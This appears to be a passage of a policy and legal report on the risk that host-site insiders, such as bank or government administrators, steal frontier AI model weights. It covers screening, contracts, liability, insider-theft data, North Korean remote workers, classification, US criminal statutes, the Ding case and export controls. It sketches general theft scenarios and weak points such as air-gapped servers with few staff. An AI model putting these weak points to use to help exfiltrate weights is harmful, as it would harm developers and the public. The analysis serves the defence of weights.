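A typical pre-employment check covers identity, past jobs, qualifications and criminal convictions. In the United States, an employer must get an applicant's written permission before buying a background report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it, so that they can dispute mistakes. Federal law doesn't limit how old a reported conviction can be, although some states do. Opexus, whose seven-year check missed the Akhter brothers' crimes, could probably have looked back further.

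Other US rules limit private employers' use of screening methods that the government uses on its own staff. Most private employers can't give applicants a lie-detector test, and several states, including California and Illinois, restrict credit checks. Employers generally can't prefer citizens over permanent residents or refugees unless a law or a government contract requires it. AWS offers to enforce nationality or clearance requirements for staff at a site, but this would be easier to arrange for a government project than for a private American company.

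Banks screen their administrators slightly more strictly than manufacturers do, because US law requires insured banks to get a regulator's consent before employing anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty. Congress relaxed the rule in 2022 for many old and minor offences. The rule may not cover a repair technician who works for another company.

In the European Union, a private employer may process criminal records only where EU or national law allows it. Brazil's highest labour court ruled in 2017 that employers may demand criminal records only when the law or the nature of the job justifies it. The court gave jobs that involve handling confidential information as an example, so Petrobras could probably ask its server administrators for their criminal records.

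Some employers pay for continuing searches of court records after hiring, but many never check again, so an administrator's debts or arrest in the tenth year on the job may go unnoticed. Even the government's old system of periodic rechecks was stricter than this.

### What suppliers use in place of clearances

Hardware provides most of the protection. For the connected version of Gemini, Google relies on the certified server and constant remote check described earlier. AWS assesses the building before installing its own equipment, so it can reject a room with poor locks. A developer sending weights to a military network may not have that option.

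Suppliers can also withhold the models they least want to lose. This is the only measure here that still works after a successful theft, because the thief gets little of value. Customers like it least, and competition is pushing suppliers to relax it. A year ago companies couldn't run Claude in their own buildings, and now some can run Fable.

Contract terms protect weights less than their length suggests. No licence specifically for frontier weights on a customer's premises appears to be public, and Cornelißen found no statement on who owns the weights in an AI Factory or whether a customer could take them elsewhere. The closest published terms are for Outposts, an older Amazon product that puts AWS racks in customers' buildings. Under those terms, only people AWS has approved may move, open or repair the equipment, except in an emergency such as a fire. The terms also ban tampering and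 reverse engineering, and require the customer to let AWS into the building.

These contract terms bind the company, but an administrator who steals the weights has usually signed nothing with the developer. The terms are useful because they require the company to take precautions, such as locking the rack and keeping visitor records. Audit rights help in the same way. An auditor who visits once a year is unlikely to see a theft but can find an unlocked cage or a dismissed employee whose badge still works. Most of the audit and monitoring options that AWS advertises instead let customers check on AWS.

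### Who pays if the weights leak?

Ordinary cloud contracts limit each side's liability to the other. Google's standard cloud terms have capped it at the fees for the previous 12 months, except when one side infringes the other's intellectual property. Large customers negotiate their own terms.

Suppose a bank pays $20 million a year for its installation and one of its administrators leaks the weights. If the cap applies, the bank owes at most $20 million. Training Gemini Ultra, an old model, reportedly cost almost ten times as much. If the exception applies, the contract doesn't limit the bank's liability. The lawyers would therefore argue about whether a theft by an employee who broke the bank's rules counts as infringement by the bank.

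Even without a cap on liability, the developer's damages would be hard to calculate. The developer keeps its copy and can go on selling access, so it hasn't lost what it spent on training. It has lost part of its lead over competitors, but that lead might have lasted only a few months anyway. If criminals use the stolen model against hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who aren't parties to the contract.

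Like a government host, the bank would lose fairly little if the weights leaked, perhaps access to the model and some of its reputation. A developer should therefore expect it to protect its deposits before the weights, unless the contract sets a large fixed payment for a leak or makes security a condition of keeping the service.

### How often do ordinary employees steal?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many employees will steal from their employer. Verizon's 2024 review of 10,626 confirmed data breaches found insiders involved in 35% of them, but 73% of those cases were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. The other insider cases, including deliberate theft, made up about 9% of all breaches. These percentages cover only breaches that somebody discovered and reported, so they don't measure what share of employees will steal.

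In its 2025 survey, the Ponemon Institute counted 7,868 insider incidents at 349 organisations and classed a quarter of them as malicious, or between five and six per organisation. However, the survey included only organisations that had already had a serious insider incident, and a company that sells insider-monitoring software paid for it. Containing an incident took 81 days on average, far longer than an administrator needs to copy a weights file.

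In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme studied 49 cases of insiders who had sabotaged computer systems. Of these insiders, 90% received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. About 30% had been arrested before, so even a perfect criminal record check would have passed most of them.

CERT's later work on stolen intellectual property found that the thieves were mostly engineers, programmers, scientists and salespeople who took things they had worked on, often within a month of leaving for another job. Administrators appeared much more often as saboteurs with a grievance than as thieves.

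These findings are mildly reassuring for weights held in a bank, since the bank's administrators didn't make the model and have no obvious next employer who would want it. But the pattern may not last, because the studies cover thefts from a time when corporate administrators rarely had a single file on their servers that was worth so much to outsiders.

### North Korean workers under false names

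North Korea has thousands of IT workers apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. Their wages help pay for its weapons programmes, and US officials have estimated that they brought in up to about $800 million in 2024. An accomplice in the United States typically receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker seems to be logging in from there.

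In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states and said that the workers in those cases had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies. In November it announced guilty pleas in cases involving more than 136 companies. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran one farm, helped workers get jobs at 309 businesses, and a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. These counts cover only schemes that investigators uncovered, and they come from separate cases, so their sum wouldn't be a national total.

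Most of these workers seem to want a salary, but some steal data. According to the Justice Department, one of the 2025 schemes gave someone overseas access to files, including export-controlled data, from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI has also warned that workers copy their employers' code and, once discovered, threaten to publish it.

A background check offers little protection here because it examines the identity an applicant gives, which may belong to someone else. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a clean background check. The engineer was a North Korean using a real American's identity, and the company's monitoring raised an alarm when the work laptop began loading malware.

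Such a worker cannot physically open a server, so a sealed virtual machine should keep the weights out of reach. In an AI Factory, a remote hire on the customer's side would have at most an account for using the model. The danger is greatest at a company that runs an unprotected copy and lets an outsourcing firm administer it remotely, because the worker with the false identity may then be two contracts removed from the developer. Meeting every administrator in person and checking their documents before granting privileged access is cheap and would defeat most of these schemes.

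### Compared with a classified site

| | Company premises | Classified site | Usually safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of administrators | Few, and perhaps none from the customer | Often many | Company |
| Screening | One check before hiring | Clearance and continuous vetting | Classified site |
| Monitoring of staff | The employer's choice | Required | Classified site |
| Guards and searches | From a badge reader to a well-guarded shared building | Guards and controlled rooms | Classified site |
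| Hardware protection for weights | Part of the main Gemini and Claude offers | Not known to be in use | Company |
| Link to the supplier | Usually live | None | Company |
| Exposure to remote hackers | Some, through that link | Low | Classified site |
| Existing foreign spies | Less likely | More likely | Company |

The live link is the company's most useful advantage, because it lets a developer end a suspect customer's access without waiting for a permission to expire. AWS manages its AI Factories through one of its ordinary cloud regions, so it can presumably also notice when equipment stops communicating. But the link also gives outside hackers a possible way in.

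The smaller staff also helps, unless it is so small that one person has both the software and physical access that the attacks described earlier require. The AI Factories separate the two by design, because the customer's staff are in the building while AWS has technical control.

The riskiest commercial arrangement is probably an air-gapped server in the building of a company with a few general-purpose administrators. The developer has no live link to the server, and the site has no cleared staff or armed guards to make up for it, so protecting the weights depends on the sealed hardware and whoever has the key to the room. Cirrascale offers Gemini in fully air-gapped form, and some customers have good reasons to want it.

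## What law applies to a host insider who copies weights?

In the United States, theft of trade secrets is the charge most likely to fit a host insider who copies a commercial model's weights. The secrecy laws that prosecutors used against Snowden and Teixeira may not apply, because the weights are probably not classified, even if they are stored on a classified network. No host insider is publicly known to have stood trial for taking frontier weights, so this assessment relies on the wording of the statutes and on cases about other secrets.

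### Are weights on a classified network classified?

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions that information must meet to be classified. An official with written authority must decide to classify it. The government must own or control it, or have produced or commissioned it. It must belong to a listed category, such as military plans or technology relating to national security. The official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Copying a file onto a classified network therefore does not by itself make its contents classified, because none of the conditions concerns where information is stored.

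A general-purpose commercial model probably fails the second condition, because its developer trained it for the open market and owns it. A definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, limits "control" to the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. An agency that merely stores a company's model in its own data center did not originate it, so the agency could not use that definition to claim control of the copy.

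The contractor rule, eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, is stricter. Information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. The government must also own, produce, commission or control at least part of the new information.

It is less clear whether the government could classify the weights of a version made specially for it, like the version of Claude that the Defense Department uses, because the developer arguably produces that version for the government. An official could try to classify it as information about the capabilities of a national security system. But classification applies to information, not to a particular copy, so if the special version were nearly identical to the commercial one, the developer might have to keep its own uncleared researchers away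 from files in its own clusters. The official would also need a national security reason, and protecting one company's lead over its rivals would not be enough.

A NASA rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1203.405 Proprietary information*, deals with a similar gap. NASA may turn down a company's proposal that it thinks would merit classification if the government had jurisdiction over it. NASA can't classify such a proposal, but it should normally explain to the company why the information needs protection.

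Information about nuclear weapons is an exception to the ownership condition, because the Energy Department can classify it under the Atomic Energy Act even when it is privately generated. This exception matters at Los Alamos. The power covers nuclear information, so it is poorly suited to classifying a general-purpose model as a whole.

### How fine-tuning changes the answer

Fine-tuning a model on secret reports may make the new weights classified without a new decision by a senior official. Under the executive order's rules on derivative classification, people who incorporate, paraphrase or restate classified information in a new form must carry over its markings. The agency also produced the new weights or had them produced, so the ownership condition no longer prevents classification.

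It is debatable whether weights "incorporate" a report that nobody can find in them. The argument that they do is strongest when the model can repeat passages of the report word for word. An agency can settle the question in advance by adding a line to its classification guide, which tells staff what information to mark and at what level.

A drive's status is separate from that of the file it holds. Like the delivery drives described earlier, a drive that has been connected to a Secret system is normally handled as Secret, even if its only file is a commercial model. Similarly, under the contractor rule, an email with no secrets in its text takes the marking of its classified attachment, but the email itself is not derivatively classified.

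| Item | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Unmodified commercial weights on a Secret network | Unclassified |
| The same weights after fine-tuning on Secret reports | Secret |
| An adapter trained on Secret reports, kept as a separate file | Adapter Secret; base weights unchanged |
| The host's drive in a Secret server | Handled as Secret, whatever it holds |
| An administrator's own drive, once connected to that server | Handled as Secret until the host shows otherwise |

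An administrator who connects a private drive therefore breaks security rules and can lose their clearance for it. Proving a crime involving classified information is harder, because prosecutors generally have to show what was on the drive.

### One administrator, several possible charges

Suppose a contractor's storage administrator has standing rights to the disk that holds an unmodified commercial model. The administrator copies the weights to a private drive, takes it home and offers the model to a start-up abroad.

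| Law | Does it fit? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 USC 793 (keeping or passing on defense information) | Doubtful | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, 18 USC 794 (delivery to a foreign government) | No, with a private buyer | Life, or death in some cases |
| Removal of classified material, 18 USC 1924 | Probably not | 5 years |
| Computer fraud, 18 USC 1030 | Doubtful | 5 years for information worth over $5,000 |
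| Economic espionage, 18 USC 1831 | Only with a link to a foreign government | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets, 18 USC 1832 | Yes | 10 years |
| Disclosure by a federal employee, 18 USC 1905 | No, for most contractors | 1 year |
| Export controls, 50 USC 4819 | Depends on the buyer | 20 years |

**Espionage Act.** Section 793 punishes people who wilfully keep or pass on information "relating to the national defense" without authority. The information does not have to be classified, and in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly. A prosecutor could argue that a model used for military planning qualifies. That argument is weaker for a commercial model, because later courts have looked for information that the government holds closely. The developer is mainly responsible for keeping a commercial model's weights secret, and it sells the use of the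 same model to the public. The argument would be stronger for a version trained for military work. Section 794 also requires delivery to a foreign government or its agents, with intent or reason to believe that the information will harm the United States or help the foreign country.

**Removal of classified material.** Section 1924 covers government employees and contractors who knowingly remove material containing classified information and intend to keep it somewhere unauthorised. It does not apply if the drive holds only unclassified weights. An administrator who copies the whole virtual disk is more exposed to this charge, because the copy may include analysts' classified prompts. Someone who takes the host's own drive has also taken government property, a separate crime under 18 USC 641.

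**Computer fraud.** The main offence requires a person to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

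That reasoning protects a storage administrator whose rights include access to the weights, but not one who borrows a colleague's login, as Snowden did, or breaks through a technical block. The court left open whether a written policy alone can put a file off limits. A host that removes administrators' access to the weights therefore improves its security and strengthens any prosecution. Tampering is easier to charge than copying because another part of the same statute punishes intentional, unauthorised damage to data with up to ten years in prison.

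Copying weights can be **theft of trade secrets**. Weights are a trade secret if their owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret and they have economic value because others don't have them. Prosecutors must show that the insider intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. Copying counts as theft even though the developer still has its file.

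The offer to a start-up makes intent easy to prove in this example. An administrator who posts the weights for free on principle is harder to convict, although downloaders would plainly benefit. If the developer sent readable weights to a server that dozens of strangers could administer, a defence lawyer would also ask whether it took reasonable measures to protect them. Encryption and a strict contract would help show that it did.

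**Economic espionage** is trade secret theft by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. Stealing weights for a private start-up abroad may not qualify.

**Disclosure by a federal employee.** Section 1905 covers trade secrets, but it applies mainly to government officers and employees, and only when they disclose the information. It does not cover most contractors, or an employee who makes a copy and keeps it. A convicted employee faces up to one year in prison and loses the job.

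### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding's case is the nearest precedent, although he worked for the developer rather than a host, and there is no indication that he took weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than 500 of the company's confidential files to his own cloud storage, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. During that time, he dealt with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

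In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had relied on Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies one November. Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer from these what Ding had intended the previous spring, Courthouse News reported.

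The seven theft convictions stood, each carrying up to ten years in prison, for a theoretical maximum of 70 years. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

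A host insider who copied weights would probably argue at sentencing that the developer suffered no actual loss, because it can still use them. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement partly on the grounds that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors could answer that federal sentencing guidelines allow judges to consider what stolen proprietary information cost to develop, which is a very large sum for a frontier model.

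One prison sentence is weak evidence of what a weights thief would get. Judge Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A complete working model would also be more useful to a thief than design documents. Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months for stealing trade secrets about detecting missile launches, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. That technology was developed for the government, as a custom military model would be.

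### Do export controls cover weights?

No export-control category currently covers model weights specifically. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have created one, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Weights can still fall under the general export regulations, where the need for a licence depends mostly on the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

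The hypothetical administrator may therefore break no export rule by sending the weights to an ordinary company in France. Sending them to a military intelligence agency in China without a licence would be illegal, and a wilful violation carries the longest ordinary prison term in the table other than life imprisonment.

Export rules can apply even if the drive never leaves the United States, because giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting a foreign national query a model probably doesn't qualify, since the user never sees the weights, but that giving access to the weights themselves probably is a release of technology. A defence lawyer might argue that weights are like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which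 the deemed-export rule excludes. No court appears to have ruled on that comparison.

Two Anthropic models were under stricter export controls for 18 days in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and took both models offline for everyone.

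Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos by exempting a list of approved organisations, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on June 30 (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026).

Legal commentators disagree about the order's basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review found it novel and uncertain. The dispute mainly concerns users' access and matters less for stolen weights. The order was addressed to Anthropic, so it is unclear whether it would have bound a host's administrator who had never seen it. A similar future order could still affect hosts, because a developer might need a licence before giving a bank's foreign administrators access to the model's weights.

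### What the developer can do itself

A developer can report a theft to the FBI, but only the government can prosecute. The developer can sue the insider under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and ask a judge to forbid use of the weights and, in extraordinary cases, to order the copy seized before the thief knows about the lawsuit. These orders are worth seeking in the first hours, while there may still be only one copy. Damages are worth little because an administrator can't repay even a small part of the cost of training a frontier model.

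The contractor that employs the administrator has more money than the administrator does. If it promised specific precautions and did not take them, the developer can sue for breach of contract, subject to any limit on liability in the contract. If the employer is a subcontractor that has no contract with the developer, the developer would have to show that the subcontractor was negligent or that it is legally responsible for its employee's theft. Legal responsibility is harder to show because the employee was acting against orders.

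A government host is the hardest to sue. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't waive the government's immunity from lawsuits. A developer with a federal contract can claim money for a breach, usually by applying first to the contracting officer and then to the Court of Federal Claims or a contract appeals board. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation for taking a trade secret, but that principle covers the government's own decisions, not a rogue administrator's theft. Negligence claims face further exceptions, including those for contractors' conduct and officials' policy judgements.

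The White House's June 2 executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for voluntary early government access to some models, subject to "appropriate" protection against insider risk and intellectual property theft. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that wants such protection to be enforceable has to put it in a contract.

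### Would the threat of prison deter an insider?

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on deterrence in 2013 and found much better evidence that a high chance of getting caught deters crime than that long sentences do. Suppose one administrator expects a 2% chance of a 15-year sentence and another expects a 30% chance of a one-year sentence. The average punishment is 0.3 years in both cases, but Nagin's findings suggest that the second threat deters more. Most of the research concerns ordinary crime, so it may not apply as well to spies and leakers.

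On that view, the law is a weak deterrent more because punishment is uncertain than because the maximum penalties are too low. A thief who keeps the weights secret may never come under suspicion. Even a known suspect may escape trial, as Snowden did by leaving the country before his employer noticed he was gone. Prosecutors charged him in June 2013, and he has lived in Russia ever since. Cases against foreign recipients can also end without a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped charges against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

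Teixeira's 15-year term was severe and widely reported. Four months after the judge imposed it, Laatsch offered secrets to a foreign government, though he worked in a division that looks for insiders and must have known the risk. One case can't show how many others the sentence deterred, but it suggests that a heavy penalty is a poor defence against someone who believes the leak is right. Such a person may accept prison or exile, and may also be the hardest to convict of trade secret theft, because they weren't trying to make money for anyone.

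A recruited insider is more likely to weigh the risks, but a foreign intelligence service can change that judgement by paying well, teaching the insider how to avoid detection and promising a way out of the country. An insider acting under threat may fear the service more than the police. For that person, a credible offer of leniency for reporting the approach early could do more to prevent the theft than a longer maximum sentence.

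The law probably works best against administrators who are tempted by money and expect an investigation. Ding's sentence weakens the deterrent a little, since a buyer might offer far more than a year's salary for a current model. Criminal penalties do little about careless insiders, who don't intend to take anything.

### Would any proposal give weights a status of their own?

No federal law specifically makes copying model weights a crime, and no pending bill appears to do so. The June 2 executive order comes closest to creating a special status by letting the director of the NSA designate a "covered frontier model" based on its hacking abilities. But the designation leads only to a voluntary arrangement with the developer and adds no penalty for an insider. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act, discussed earlier, covers weights but creates no offence either.

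The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill, would have given the Commerce Department clearer power to control exports of AI systems, but Congress did not pass it. After the June 2026 order, members of Congress asked whether the department meant to apply such controls generally through formal rulemaking (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). No general rule is publicly known to have followed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it creates no offence for a host's staff.

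Congress could close the main gap by making it an offence to knowingly copy a designated model's weights from a host's system without the developer's permission. Prosecutors would then not need to prove a motive, a foreign buyer or a breach of access rights. The law would have to exempt routine backups and weights the developer has published, and the designation should expire once a model is too old to be worth stealing.
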